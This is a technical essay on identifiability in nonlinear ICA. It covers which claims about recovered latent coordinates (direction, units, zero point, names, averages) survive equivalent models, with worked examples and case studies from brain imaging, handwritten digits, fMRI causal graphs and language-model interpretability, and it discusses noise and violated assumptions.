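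Stevens was willing to allow means and standard deviations on ordinal scales. He wrote that they often lead to useful results in practice and are wrong only to the extent that the steps of the scale are unequal. This defence is reasonable for a questionnaire designed to have roughly equal steps, but it is weaker for a recovered coordinate, because the separation theorem doesn't limit how unequal the steps can be.

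### Reporting quantiles

Reporting each coordinate as a quantile, the percentage of observations at or below it, avoids an arbitrary scale. The earlier calculation shows that the quantile scale is unique up to reversal. The distribution function F removes any increasing distortion in a laboratory's model, while a decreasing distortion changes each percentage to 100 minus its value. *Estimation of Rényi Entropy and Mutual Information Based on Generalized Nearest-Neighbor Graphs* (2010) uses the same conversion to reduce mutual information to the entropy of the quantiles. The conversion requires F to be continuous, since tied values would make the quantiles jump.

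Poverty researchers have a similar problem with ordinal indicators, because the usual poverty gap is a threshold minus a household's level, divided by that threshold. *Measuring the depth of multidimensional poverty with ordinal data* (2026) rules out subtraction and division for such indicators and proposes a gap based on position instead.

Differences between quantiles are meaningful because a gap of 10 points contains 10 per cent of the population on any scale. Quantiles can also be averaged. If the day shift defines the quantiles, the first machine's average quantile at night is 75, which means that a night-time draw has a 75 per cent chance of exceeding a daytime one.

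The unit, however, comes from the population the analyst sampled. The table gives the quantile of the same draw, 2, for the first machine.

| Reference population | Quantile of a draw of 2 |
|---|---|
| Day shift | 86 |
| Night shift | 49 |
| Both shifts equally | 68 |
| One fifth day, four fifths night | 56 |

The machine and the observation are the same in every row. If a laboratory collects more data at night, its old observations will move down the scale. Two laboratories that sample the shifts in different proportions will disagree about where every draw falls on the scale.

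Researchers can agree on a fixed reference population and publish its distribution. Hand describes this arrangement for ten rocks numbered in order of hardness. A new rock gets the number of the softest reference rock that is harder than it. Averaging these numbers is meaningless under the representational theory of measurement, which requires numbers to mirror relations between objects. It is acceptable under the operational theory, which defines a quantity by the procedure that measures it, because anyone with the same ten rocks can reproduce the average. A published reference population for a source serves the same purpose as the rocks, and the average then describes the source relative to that population.

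Even with a fixed reference, equal steps in percentile cover unequal ranges of draw. On the daytime scale, the step from the 50th to the 60th percentile covers 0.22 units of draw, while the step from the 89th to the 99th covers 2.40. Values that are rare in the reference population are compressed most. At night, 22 per cent of the first machine's draws lie above the daytime 99th percentile, so they all fall within the last point of the scale.

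Quantiles also contain no information about the shape of the distribution in the reference population, because they are uniformly distributed there by construction. They do preserve the comparison with another condition. The density of the night-time draws on the daytime quantile scale (0 to 1) equals the night-to-day likelihood ratio, which is 0.53 at the daytime median and 2.46 at the daytime 95th percentile.

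The logarithm of that likelihood ratio could serve as a scale. For the first machine it is 0.67·s − 1.10, which is linear in s, so equal steps in draw give equal steps on this scale. The log ratio is also linear for N(0, 1) and N(1, 1), but for many pairs of conditions it is not. If a Gaussian source with mean 0 changes only its variance, the log ratio depends on s² and is therefore the same for s and −s.

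The unit can also come from the observed variables. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models*, measure the distance between two hidden points by the shortest path between their images in the data space, along the surface the model generates. They prove that any two equivalent models give the same distance under mild conditions, chiefly that the decoder is smooth and invertible on its range. They also trained 30 models from different starting points on images of handwritten digits, and another 30 on photographs of faces. For each dataset, they measured the distances between the same 100 pairs in every model. Relative to their averages, these distances varied less from model to model than straight-line distances between the hidden points.

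We cannot learn anything about a single source from such a distance alone. If there are as many observed variables as sources and the observations fill a convex region, the shortest path between two observations is a straight line. To obtain a scale for one source, we have to follow the path the observation takes when that source changes and the others stay fixed.

In the workshop, the readings trace a curve of length 3.17 as the first machine's draw rises from 1 to 2, and one of length 5.10 as it rises from 2 to 3. These lengths are the same whatever componentwise distortion the model contains, but they depend on the instruments' units. If the second instrument's readings were ten times smaller, the lengths would be almost equal, at 1.05 and 1.12. Syrota and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of metric affects the result, but argue that choosing one is usually easy because most data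 have units of measurement. However, the workshop's instruments measure different things, and their units do not determine how to weigh a change in one reading against a change in the other.

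## What an interpreter can say about a recovered coordinate

Besides reading quantities off a recovered coordinate, an interpreter may raise it to see what changes, average it over a group, or sound an alarm when it passes a threshold. Xi and Bloem-Reddy call their test for such uses task identifiability. A task selects points in the space of the sources, such as the coordinates of a particular observation, and computes a result from those points, the model and the data. The task is identifiable if all models that give the data the same distribution lead to the same result.

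Suppose one model assigns an observation the coordinates s and an equivalent model assigns it φ(s). The task is identifiable if the point selected in the second model is always the image under φ of the point selected in the first, and the computation gives the same result from both. Points that come from observations meet the first requirement automatically, because φ relates the two models' coordinates for the same observation, but numbers that a user picks may not meet it.

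Xi and Bloem-Reddy illustrate this with two laboratories that have different but equivalent models. Without looking at any observation, both choose the same value c for the hidden variables and decode it into a synthetic observation. The results generally differ, because c "has no inherent meaning in either model". Simulating an intervention by setting a hidden cause to a fixed number is the same kind of task.

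In the workshop, suppose Laboratory A happens to recover the two power draws, while Laboratory B recovers their base-2 logarithms. Both decode the point (1, 2). For Laboratory A, this point means draws of 1 and 2, which give the reading (3, −1). For Laboratory B, it means draws of 2 and 4, which give the reading (6, 0).

### One operation at a time

In two observations from the day shift, the machines draw 1 and 2 in the morning and 4 and 1 in the afternoon. Laboratory A's coordinates for these observations are (1, 2) and (4, 1), and Laboratory B's are (0, 1) and (2, 0). The table shows what each instruction means for the first machine's draw.

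| Instruction for the first coordinate | Draw in Laboratory A | Draw in Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Give the morning observation the afternoon's value | 4 | 4 |
| Add 1 to the afternoon's value | 5 | 8 |
| Average the two values | 2.5 | 2 |
| Repeat the step from morning to afternoon | 7 | 16 |
| Flag every value above 1.5 | above 1.5 | above 2.83 |
| Flag every value above the morning's | above 1 | above 1 |

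Copying a value from one observation to another gives the reading (6, 14) in both laboratories. Such agreement is guaranteed only if the copied value forms a possible combination with the other coordinates, because equivalent models have to agree only at source values that occur. Values copied within one shift always meet this condition, since independent draws can occur in any combination. If the ranges of the draws differ between shifts, copying a value from a night observation to a day observation can produce a combination that never occurs.

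In Laboratory B, adding 1 to the coordinate doubles the draw. For the morning observation, where the first machine draws 1, both laboratories would get 2, so agreement in a single test case proves little. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that shifting any coordinate by any amount is well defined only if equivalent models differ by a translation. Recovery up to an affine function, which Gaussian sources allow, is not enough, because a step of 1 could still be large or small and could go in the wrong direction.

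The average of two values lies between them on every increasing or decreasing scale, but the halfway point depends on the scale. If both laboratories move the first coordinate gradually from the morning's value to the afternoon's and hold the second fixed, they pass through the same observations in the same order, but at different speeds. If each laboratory instead moves both coordinates along a straight line in its own coordinates, the paths also differ, so that when the first draw reaches 2, the second is 1.67 in Laboratory A and 1.41 in Laboratory B.

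Syrota and colleagues suggest a different average, the point with the smallest average squared distance to the data, measured along the surface the model generates. There may be several such points, but equivalent models give the same set. In the workshop, the shortest path between the morning and afternoon readings is a straight line, so both laboratories get its midpoint, the reading (4, 7), which corresponds to draws of 2.85 and 1.15. Like the distances, this average depends on how the instruments are scaled. An identifiable distance also need not be useful. Syrota and colleagues point out that a distance that is 0 for identical points and 1 for all others is identifiable but reveals little.

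Repeating a step and averaging are both well defined if equivalent models differ only by an affine function. Even then, two laboratories that agree on the scale could generate different observations when they extrapolate, because nothing constrains the decoder beyond the values that occur in the data.

Step sizes along two coordinates can't be compared, even with affine recovery, because each coordinate has its own unit. Suppose the draws change from (4, 1) to (6, 2). The first machine has changed more in Laboratory A, by 2 compared with 1, but the second has changed more in Laboratory B, by 1 compared with 0.58. Similarly, the first machine's change between morning and afternoon could be 3 in one training run and 2 in another, even with the same model, the same data and an equally good fit. Using changes in quantile, or in the readings themselves, avoids this problem.

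An interpreter can use a threshold defined by a reference observation. Laboratories A and B disagree about whether a draw of 2 exceeds 1.5, but they agree that it exceeds the morning's draw. If one laboratory's axis is reversed, "above" and "below" swap. A second reference observation solves this, because "on the same side of the morning's value as the afternoon's" means the same in either direction.

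### Direction, units, zero point and name

An interpreter can say that the first machine drew 3 kilowatts more in the afternoon only after establishing which coordinate represents that machine's draw, which direction means an increase, and what the unit is. Saying that the draw quadrupled requires knowing the zero point instead of the unit. Both claims also require knowing the shape of the scale, since a distorted scale preserves neither differences nor ratios. Evidence for one of these properties does not establish the others.

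The direction of a recovered coordinate takes the least evidence to establish. If the range of the sources is connected and the coordinate is accurate, one pair of observations is enough. For example, a power meter reading from the morning and another from the afternoon can show which end of the coordinate means a higher draw for every observation. If the data form several separate clouds, each cloud needs its own pair. The auxiliary variable can replace the meter if the analyst already knows its effect. If the machine is known to work harder at night, for instance, the end of the coordinate more typical of night is the high end. The direction of a folded coordinate can indicate only the strength of the source, not its sign.

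The number of meter readings needed to assign a unit to a recovered coordinate depends on which ambiguity remains. If the coordinate is a multiple of the source, one reading at a non-zero draw is enough. If it is an affine function of the source, two readings at different draws are enough. If it is an unknown increasing function of the source, the analyst needs readings throughout the range.

A coordinate value of 0 in Laboratory B means a draw of 1, and in many models it means only the average of the training data. To support a claim that a source is absent, the analyst needs an observation in which it was absent, such as a reading with the machine switched off. The source's range sometimes helps locate zero. A draw cannot be negative, so zero draw lies at one end of the coordinate, although in Laboratory B that end is at minus infinity. If a source is Gaussian with mean 0 and only its variance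 changes, the likelihood ratio between two conditions reaches its highest or lowest value at s = 0. The analyst can use this to locate zero on any scale and tell which observations lie on the same side of it, but not which side is positive.

A name links a coordinate to something outside the model. The coordinate's number in the list cannot do that, since coordinate 1 in one run may be coordinate 4 in the next. The best evidence for a name comes from an experiment. If an engineer changes the load on the first machine only, and only one recovered coordinate moves, that coordinate should be named after the machine. Decoding a range of the coordinate's values and looking at the results gives weaker evidence, but it shows what the coordinate does in the model. A correlation with a label is weaker still, because other properties of the data may correlate with the same label.

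### Brain-imaging components

*Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* includes an early attempt to interpret such features in real data. The data came from nine healthy volunteers and were recorded with 306-channel magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity. The researchers cut the recordings from two ten-minute sessions, in which each volunteer rested, into 12.5-second segments and trained time-contrastive learning on them. All volunteers shared one network with ten output features, but each session had its own classifier because a common one mainly learned artificial differences between sessions.

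The researchers then applied the network to other sessions, in which the volunteers received blocks of sounds, images or touches, separated by rests. They averaged each feature over a block and trained a linear classifier to label the block as sound, image, touch or rest. Time-contrastive learning was consistently more accurate than the comparison methods, and networks with three or four layers did better than a linear one.

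The theory supports averaging here because the learned features are a linear mixture of the folded sources plus a constant, and a linear classifier can adapt to that mixture. Averaging would be risky on an arbitrary nonlinear scale. Because the classifier can adapt to the mixture, its accuracy is little evidence about any single feature. The paper notes that a simple rescaling to uncorrelated features of equal variance could replace the final linear ICA step without affecting accuracy. The result therefore supports the claim that the ten features together carry information about the stimulus, but it does not show whether each one is a separate source.

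To show what the network had learned, the researchers picked one of the ten output units by hand and averaged the sensor signals, weighted by the unit's activity. They describe a pattern over both temporal regions, at the sides of the head, "with negative contribution from the occipito-parietal region", towards the back. If the feature's sign is arbitrary, one could equally well describe a pattern at the back of the head with a negative contribution from the sides. The signs show only that the two regions contribute in opposite directions, not that activity at the back fell or that it inhibited activity at the sides.

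This unit may also still be a mixture of several sources. The researchers observed that most of the patterns resembled brain networks from earlier studies and that none looked like an artefact. This is reasonable evidence for naming a pattern after a brain region, because the comparison is with something outside the model. They made no claims about units of measurement or amounts, which is consistent with the monotone ambiguity in their theory.

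### Handwritten digits

Sorrenson and colleagues named individual coordinates. They trained their invertible network on 240,000 images of handwritten digits, with the digit label as the auxiliary variable. They then moved each coordinate from two standard deviations below its mean to two above, kept the others at their means, and looked at the decoded images. Twenty-two coordinates had a visible effect. Eight changed features of all digits, such as slant, line thickness, height, and the separate widths of the upper and lower halves. The other 14 changed particular strokes, such as the lower right stroke of a 2.

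These names are justified because the images show which end of the coordinate is wide and which is narrow. The range from −2 to +2 standard deviations is also better than a range of fixed values. If the sources are Gaussian given the label, equivalent models differ by an affine function of each coordinate, and the mean and standard deviation change accordingly. Every equivalent model then gives the same series of images, possibly in reverse order. This would no longer hold with an unknown nonlinear distortion, but a range from the 2nd to the 98th percentile would still work.

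For several coordinates, the name is only approximate. Sorrenson and colleagues report that width is "somewhat entangled with slant". The network may have failed to separate two sources, or people who write wider digits may also tend to slant them because a single habit of the hand changes both. In theory, the method recovers the sources that generated the data, whether or not each has a name, and we cannot tell which explanation is right by looking at images.

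The guarantee does not cover 22 coordinates. With two statistics per source, ten digit labels are enough for only four sources, as Sorrenson and colleagues acknowledge. In their simulation with two sources, three labels gave essentially the same results as the five that the theory requires. This suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary, but it does not establish that the digit coordinates are the true sources.

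Their ranking of the coordinates is harder to defend. They measure each coordinate's importance by its standard deviation, by analogy with principal component analysis, a linear method that rotates the data so that the first axis has the largest variance. Standard deviations are comparable under a rotation because it preserves all lengths, but their network preserves only volume. If two coordinates have standard deviations of 2 and 1, we can halve the first and double the second, which reverses the ranking without changing the volume or how well the model fits.

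Sorrenson and colleagues also made heat maps showing how much each pixel changes when a coordinate moves from one standard deviation below the mean to one above. These maps do not depend on the coordinate's unit or direction. The total change in the image would therefore be a better measure of importance, although it depends on choosing to count every pixel equally. The cut-off at 22 is sounder than the ranking because it is based mainly on seeing that the remaining coordinates had no visible effect on the images.

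### Causal graphs from fMRI

The 2020 paper by Khemakhem and colleagues uses recovered sources without naming or measuring any of them. The aim was to find which brain regions influence which, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. One man had a scan on each of 84 successive days, with 518 observations a day from six regions in and around the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory. The day served as the auxiliary variable.

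Suppose there are two regions, and x_1 influences x_2 but not the reverse. Then x_1 depends only on a hidden disturbance n_1, while x_2 depends on x_1 and on a second, independent disturbance n_2. This is a nonlinear ICA model with the disturbances as sources. Region x_1 is independent of n_2, while the other three region-disturbance pairs are dependent. The method recovers the disturbances and tests all four pairs. If exactly one pair appears independent, the region in that pair is the cause. Otherwise the method gives no direction.

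None of the remaining ambiguities affects this task. Invertible changes to a disturbance preserve independence, so its unit, direction and scale do not matter. Its place in the list does not matter either, because the conclusion depends on which region appears in the independent pair, and the regions have fixed names. A folded coordinate, such as |n_2|, is less safe. If x_1 is independent of n_2, it is also independent of |n_2|, but x_1 can be independent of |n_2| and still depend on the sign of n_2.

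Khemakhem and colleagues compared the resulting graph with the known anatomical connections. With iVAE, two of the arrows matched no direct anatomical connection, but both could represent an indirect influence through another region. The incorrect arrows from time-contrastive learning could not be explained this way. This favours iVAE, but an anatomically possible arrow may not reflect a real influence, and the data come from one person.

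An arrow in this graph shows that one region influences another, but not how strongly or whether it raises or lowers activity. With the recovered model, an analyst could also ask what x_2 would have been in a particular observation if x_1 had been different and the disturbance n_2 had stayed the same. The analyst takes the coordinate of n_2 from that observation, changes x_1 to a value within its observed range, and decodes. Equivalent models give the same answer because x_1 has its own measured units and n_2 comes from an observation.

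### Concepts in language models

Similar questions arise for the activations of language models, the lists of numbers they compute as they process text. Researchers try to break activations down into concepts, such as the language of a sentence or the gender of a person in it. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) grades the recovery of concepts as up to rescaling, up to a matrix, or up to nonlinear functions of the coordinates, much as theorists grade the recovery of sources. Much of this work assumes that activations are linear in the concepts, which rules out nonlinear distortion. In *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025), for example, a general theorem leaves a componentwise transformation undetermined, and assuming a linear mapping narrows this to a rescaling.

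If a representation is known only up to an invertible linear map, a single coordinate has no meaning, because an equivalent model can mix it with the others. Adding the difference between two texts' activations to a third text's activations is still well defined. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) shows that, for a class of models that includes GPT-style language models, identical output distributions imply representations that agree up to an invertible linear map. This result requires exact equality, and the paper constructs two models with nearly identical outputs but very different representations, related by a nonlinear transformation.

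Non-negative activations can fix the direction of a recovered coordinate. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) studies networks trained as classifiers, with positive hidden variables that follow exponential distributions given the class. It proves that each neuron equals one hidden variable times a positive constant if the network has exactly as many neurons as hidden variables, its activations cannot be negative, and training favours small activations. A higher activation then means more of the variable, and zero means none, but the unit of measurement remains unknown. In the paper's simulations, networks with non-negative outputs slowly came to match single variables, while networks with unrestricted outputs continued to mix them.

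Researchers often look for concepts with sparse autoencoders, which write each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) lists order and scale as the remaining ambiguities, as in linear ICA. Its definition of recovery also allows an alternative dictionary to split one feature into several finer ones. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a more serious ambiguity arises when directions in the dictionary are too similar, because different sparse combinations can then produce the same activation. An interpreter could then not tell which concepts are present in a text or how strongly.

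Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call a sparse autoencoder identifiable if independent training runs agree on the dictionary and the weights up to order and sign. They prove that agreement on the dictionary does not guarantee agreement on the weights. Two runs could therefore support the same list of names but different claims about which names apply to a text. They also note that many sparse autoencoders allow only positive weights, so their dictionaries often contain a direction and its near opposite as two separate features. An interpreter who names these features separately may miss that they are two ends of one axis. They add that stable features need not be the true concepts, though features that change from run to run cannot all be true concepts.

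Interpreters also steer models by adding a direction to the activations as the model generates text. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, learn such directions from pairs of texts that differ in a few unlabelled concepts. Under their assumptions, adding a learned direction changes exactly one concept, by an unknown amount λ. Because λ can be negative, adding the direction for formality could make a text either more or less formal. Joshi and colleagues suggest naming each concept by adding its direction and reading the output, which would also reveal the sign of λ.

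Joshi and colleagues report an MCC against the concept labels of 0.90 for word pairs with correlated concepts, compared with 0.58 for GemmaScope, an existing set of sparse autoencoders. For refusal, the model's tendency to decline requests, the scores were 0.62 and 0.61. These scores measure how well the coordinates match named concepts, but they don't depend on a coordinate's units or sign. Joshi and colleagues also report that their direction for gender produced mostly female pronouns at a strength of 1, while GemmaScope's needed a higher strength. The comparison is informative only if the two directions have the same length, since doubling a direction halves the strength it needs. A pair of reference texts would provide a common unit. Each method could add its direction multiplied by the difference between its own coordinate values for the two texts, so that the direction's length and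 sign cancel.

A successful steering experiment can support the claim that adding a direction makes the text more formal without showing that the model itself uses that direction to represent formality. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that perturbations at right angles to a steering direction could have nearly the same effect on the output, across several models and traits.

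An interpreter can name a coordinate correctly and still not know what it measures. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) describes activations as approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of different concepts given the text. A higher value would then mean that the concept is more probable given the text. For example, a short sentence that is certainly in French could score higher than a long passage that is probably in French, even though the passage contains more French words.

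## Observation noise and violated assumptions

Real instruments make random errors, so the same source values can give different readings. The usual model adds noise ε that is independent of the sources:

x = f(s) + ε.

With observation noise, a reading x no longer determines f(s), so we cannot recover s just by applying f⁻¹ to x. The identifiability proofs also compare noise-free densities. To use them, we first have to show that two models with the same distribution of noisy readings also have the same distribution of f(s).

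### Noise of known distribution

The iVAE theory of Khemakhem and colleagues takes this step by deconvolution. It assumes that both models have the same noise distribution. The characteristic function of a random variable x is the average of e^(iω·x), as a function of ω, and it determines the distribution of x. Because the noise is independent of the signal f(s), the average of the product is the product of the averages:

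E[e^(iω·x)] = E[e^(iω·f(s))] · E[e^(iω·ε)].

If two models give x the same distribution at some value of u, the left-hand sides of their equations are equal, and so are their noise factors. Dividing by the noise factor shows that they also give f(s) the same distribution. The rest of the proof is the same as without noise.

The division works only where the noise factor is not zero, so the theorem requires the factor's zeros to form a set of measure zero. Characteristic functions are continuous, so two that agree everywhere else also agree at those zeros. Gaussian noise with variance 1 has the factor e^(−ω²/2), which is never zero. Uniform noise between −1 and 1 has the factor sin(ω)/ω, which is zero only at isolated points. But the theorem does not cover noise with density (1 − cos ε)/(πε²), whose factor is zero whenever |ω| > 1, which erases all finer detail in the distribution of f(s).

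Even a valid division can amplify estimation error. At ω = 3 the Gaussian factor is 0.011, so dividing by it multiplies any error in the estimated characteristic function of the data by about 90. The analyst also has to know the noise distribution exactly. If the noise has variance 1 and the analyst assumes 0.5, the division leaves Gaussian noise of variance 0.5 in the recovered signal, which the model can only fit as part of the sources.

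### Noise of unknown distribution

If the observations are independent and the noise distribution is unknown, the analyst may be unable to tell how much of the variation is noise. Hälvä and colleagues solve this problem with structured nonlinear ICA, which uses dependence over time or space. In a time series, the signal is dependent across time, while the noise is independent at each moment and has a constant distribution. Any dependence between readings at different times therefore comes from the signal.

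They prove that the noisy readings determine the distributions of the signal over time and of the noise, except that a constant can be added to one and subtracted from the other. The noise can have any distribution, even one without a mean, but the signal has to meet three conditions.

The first condition limits its tails. The probability of a value larger than t must fall at least as fast as e^(−B·t^r), for some r above 1.5 and some positive B. A Gaussian signal meets this condition with r = 2. The workshop fails it because the sum of two exponential draws has r = 1.

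The second requires dependence between two moments. For every complex η, the average of e^(η·z_2) given z_1 must not be zero for all values of z_1, where z_1 and z_2 are the signal at the two moments. For example, let the signal be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let its correlation between the two moments be ρ. The average is then

cosh η + ρ·z_1·sinh η.

At η = iπ/2 the first term is zero and the second is iρz_1. The condition therefore fails if ρ = 0 and holds otherwise.

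The third condition excludes signals with a Gaussian component, because part of such a component could equally be noise. For example, a Gaussian signal might have variance 2, a covariance of 0.5 between neighbouring time points and no covariance at longer gaps. With added Gaussian noise of variance 1, the observations have the same distribution as those from a Gaussian signal of variance 1.5 with the same covariances and Gaussian noise of variance 1.5. Hälvä and colleagues note that the condition holds whenever the range of f is bounded, but concede that it is hard to interpret in practice.

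Their theorem on time-dependent sources shows that each source can be recovered up to order and a componentwise transformation once the signal's distribution is known. Noise of unknown distribution therefore adds no ambiguity to the sources. *Identifiable Feature Learning for Spatial Data with Nonlinear ICA* (2023) uses the same noisy model and conditions for spatial data.

In simulations with 12 or 24 observed variables, their model recovered the sources better than iVAE did, even though they gave iVAE the true hidden states as its auxiliary variable. The other models that allow for noise still reconstructed the noise-free observations well, so accurate reconstruction is not evidence that the recovered sources are correct. These experiments used a model that assumed Gaussian noise, so they do not test the claim about arbitrary noise.

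The theorem also requires the noise to be independent of the signal. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, give the example of a chest X-ray, where the hidden variable is the state of a patient's lung cancer and the noise is how deeply the patient breathed in. The disease can affect breathing, and breathing affects many parts of the image at once. Earlier proofs assume that three blocks of each observation are independent given the hidden variables. Li and colleagues measure how far the data depart from this assumption and show that the error in the recovered variables is at most proportional to the departure. However, they measure this error by comparing all the recovered variables together with an invertible function of all the true ones, so a single coordinate may still mix several sources. They prove separation only for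 small departures, with independent sources and sparse structure, and leave approximate separation to future work.

### The source behind one observation

A noisy reading does not determine the source value, even when the model is known exactly. Suppose a source s is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2, and an instrument reads x = s + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise of variance 2. Given a reading of 0, the posterior distribution of the source is N(0, 1), so the source lies between −1.96 and 1.96 with 95 per cent probability. Readings of other, independent source values would not narrow this range.

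If an equivalent model uses the coordinate φ(s), its posterior is the distribution of φ(s), so both models lead to the same inference from the reading. But if each laboratory reduces its posterior to a single number, φ may not map one number to the other. The table compares the scales s and e^s for this reading.

| Summary of the posterior | On the scale s | Exponential of that value | On the scale e^s |
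|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 1 | 1.65 |
| Peak of the density | 0 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Median | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Central 95 per cent interval | −1.96 to 1.96 | 0.14 to 7.10 | 0.14 to 7.10 |

The posterior median transforms with the change of scale, but the posterior mean generally does not, just as with population quantiles and averages. Posterior means are therefore safe to use only if equivalent models differ by an affine function.

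The posterior means of two observations can change order with the scale, as the averages of two conditions can. If a second reading has the posterior N(0.3, 0.01), its mean is higher than the first reading's on the scale s but lower on the scale e^s (1.36 compared with 1.65). The medians have the same order on both scales.

The same problem affects denoising. Hälvä and colleagues estimate noise-free readings by decoding the posterior means of the sources. In the example, a model that represents the source as e^s would decode 1.65, which corresponds to s = 0.5, while a model that represents it as s would decode 0. The two models would agree if both decoded the posterior medians, or if both averaged the decoded readings over the whole posterior.

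Noise also makes the sources dependent in the posterior, even if they are independent in the model. If the workshop's first instrument is accurate and the second is very noisy, a total of 3 means that a higher draw by one machine implies a lower draw by the other. The iVAE experiments approximate the posterior with independent Gaussians, which cannot represent this dependence. The iVAE consistency theorem requires an approximation that can match the true posterior, so the theorem does not apply here.

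Even a correct model can have a low MCC. In the example with variance 2, the exact model's posterior means have a correlation of 0.71 with the source, and random draws from the posterior have a correlation of only 0.5. Khemakhem and colleagues computed their MCC from such draws, but they had added very little noise.

### Sources that depend on each other given u

If the sources are dependent given u, a method that looks for independent coordinates can fit the data perfectly and still return mixtures of the sources. This can happen, for example, when two Gaussian sources have mean 0 and variance 1 in each of three conditions, but their correlation changes between conditions.

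| Condition | Correlation of the sources | Variances of (s_1 + s_2)/√2 and (s_1 − s_2)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| u_0 | 0 | 1 and 1 |
| u_1 | 0.6 | 1.6 and 0.4 |
| u_2 | −0.3 | 0.7 and 1.3 |

The scaled sum and difference are independent in every condition, and their variances change in different enough ways to meet iVAE's assumptions. The theorem therefore guarantees recovery of the sum and difference, up to order and scale. Because the model fits exactly, the analyst could not tell from the data that anything was wrong.

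*ICE-BeeM* (2020) allows sources to depend on each other through the baseline part of the density, provided that this part is the same at every value of u and that u acts on each source separately. The baseline then cancels when we subtract log densities at different values of u, as in the iVAE proof. For Gaussian sources with mean 0, the off-diagonal entry of the inverse covariance matrix must therefore stay the same as u changes, but in the table it changes from 0 to −0.94 between u_0 and u_1. The general ICE-BeeM theorem provides only weak identifiability, in which an invertible matrix can still mix the sources' statistics, so separating the sources requires further conditions.

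### Too little variability

If u changes the sources in too few ways, the result can again be a mixture, like the false pair that was consistent with both workshop shifts. *Continual Learning of Nonlinear Independent Representations* (2024) shows that the failure can be partial. It divides the hidden variables into those whose distributions change and those whose distributions stay fixed. Its theory recovers the changing variables only as a group when there are few distributions, but separately when there are more.

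A model can also meet the assumption so narrowly that the guarantee has little practical value. Suppose two Gaussian sources with mean 0 both have variance 1 by day, and variances of 2 and 2.1 at night. Rotating them by 45 degrees makes each coordinate an equal mixture of both sources. This rotation is wrong because its coordinates are correlated at night, but the correlation is only 0.02. A model that treats the coordinates as independent differs from the true one by 0.0003 nats per night-time observation in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

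### The wrong number of sources

A model with too few sources generally returns mixtures. Let s_1 and s_2 be independent Gaussians with variance 1, and let two instruments with a little equal noise read

x_1 = s_1 + 0.5·s_2,  x_2 = s_2.

A model with one Gaussian source and equal noise on both instruments fits best when its source follows the direction in which the readings vary most. The coordinate along that direction is proportional to 0.79·s_1 + 1.01·s_2, a mixture of both sources.

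However, the other sources can still be separated if the missing source is added to the readings and is independent of the other sources and across time, because it then meets the definition of noise in structured nonlinear ICA.

A model with too many sources can split one source into several. If s is Gaussian with variance 1, we can write it as (a + b)/√2, where a and b are independent Gaussians with variance 1. A decoder that uses only this sum generates the same data distribution. The data contain no information about a − b, and a and b each have a correlation of about 0.71 with s. The iVAE theory excludes this decoder by requiring the mixing function to be injective, so that different source values never give the same noise-free observation, but an ordinary neural network does not enforce this.

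### Discrete observations

The published version of the 2020 iVAE paper claimed that its result also covered discrete data. Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim in a corrigendum. The theorem assumes that the mapping from sources to observations is injective. Discrete data violate this assumption because a continuous source has far more possible values than a yes-or-no observation. Khemakhem and colleagues kept their experiments on discrete data, which they say strongly suggest that identification is possible, but a proof would need a different argument.

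Counts are easier to handle than yes-or-no data. *Toward the Identifiability of Comparative Deep Generative Models* (2024) proves that Poisson noise, and negative binomial noise with a fixed shape, reduce to the noise-free problem. For a Poisson count x with a random rate λ, we can see why from the identity

E[z^x] = E[e^(λ(z − 1))].

The distribution of the counts determines the left-hand side for every z between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is the Laplace transform of the distribution of λ, which determines that distribution. Count noise therefore leaves the same ambiguity as noise-free data. If the noise-free model separates the sources, each recovered coordinate is a distorted version of a single source. *Independent Component Discovery in Temporal Count Data* (2026) uses a Poisson observation model in structured nonlinear ICA.

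A yes-or-no observation provides much less information. If the probability m of a yes varies, the data determine only its average. A probability that is always 0.5 gives the same distribution of answers as one that is 0.1 half the time and 0.9 the other half. With several such variables, the data also determine averages of products such as m_1·m_2, but never the average of m_1². The 2024 paper proves that identifiability fails for yes-or-no noise without further assumptions, and conjectures that it fails for any observation with a fixed, finite set of possible values.

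More observed variables can make up for much of this loss. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, study p yes-or-no variables, such as answers to test questions. The chance of a yes on question j is a known increasing function of β_j + α_j·z, where z contains the hidden traits, β_j sets how easy the question is, and α_j sets how strongly it depends on each trait. If the distribution of z is unknown, almost no parameters are exactly identifiable, because a suitable change in that distribution can offset any small enough change in the parameters. For example, if z is a single Gaussian trait, adjusting its distribution only between −1 and 1 can offset a small change in one question's β_j.

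However, Cui and Xu also prove that two parameter settings with the same distribution of answers can differ by at most C·e^(−c·(log p)²), for positive constants C and c. This equals C·p^(−c·log p), so it shrinks faster than any fixed power of p. The comparison ignores rotations of z, so the result does not separate the traits. It also does not fill the gap in the iVAE paper, because each probability depends on a weighted sum of the traits rather than on an unknown nonlinear mixture.

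*Binary Independent Component Analysis* (2021) provides numerical evidence, but not a proof, that the mixing matrix is identifiable from binary data in many cases. The paper's experiments used the exact joint distributions of pairs of variables, which removed all sampling error, and in those cases the method recovered the matrix essentially to machine precision. Whether it succeeded depended on the numbers of segments and observed variables, in close agreement with a count of equations and unknowns.

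### Mixing that is not invertible

When the mixing function is not invertible, the information lost depends on which source values produce the same reading. If an instrument measures s², the source is folded, and the values 2 and −2 both give a reading of 4. If both values are equally likely given that reading, the posterior mean is 0, although the source is certainly not 0. Any number between −2 and 2 is a median, so the median does not help either, and the analyst should report both values.

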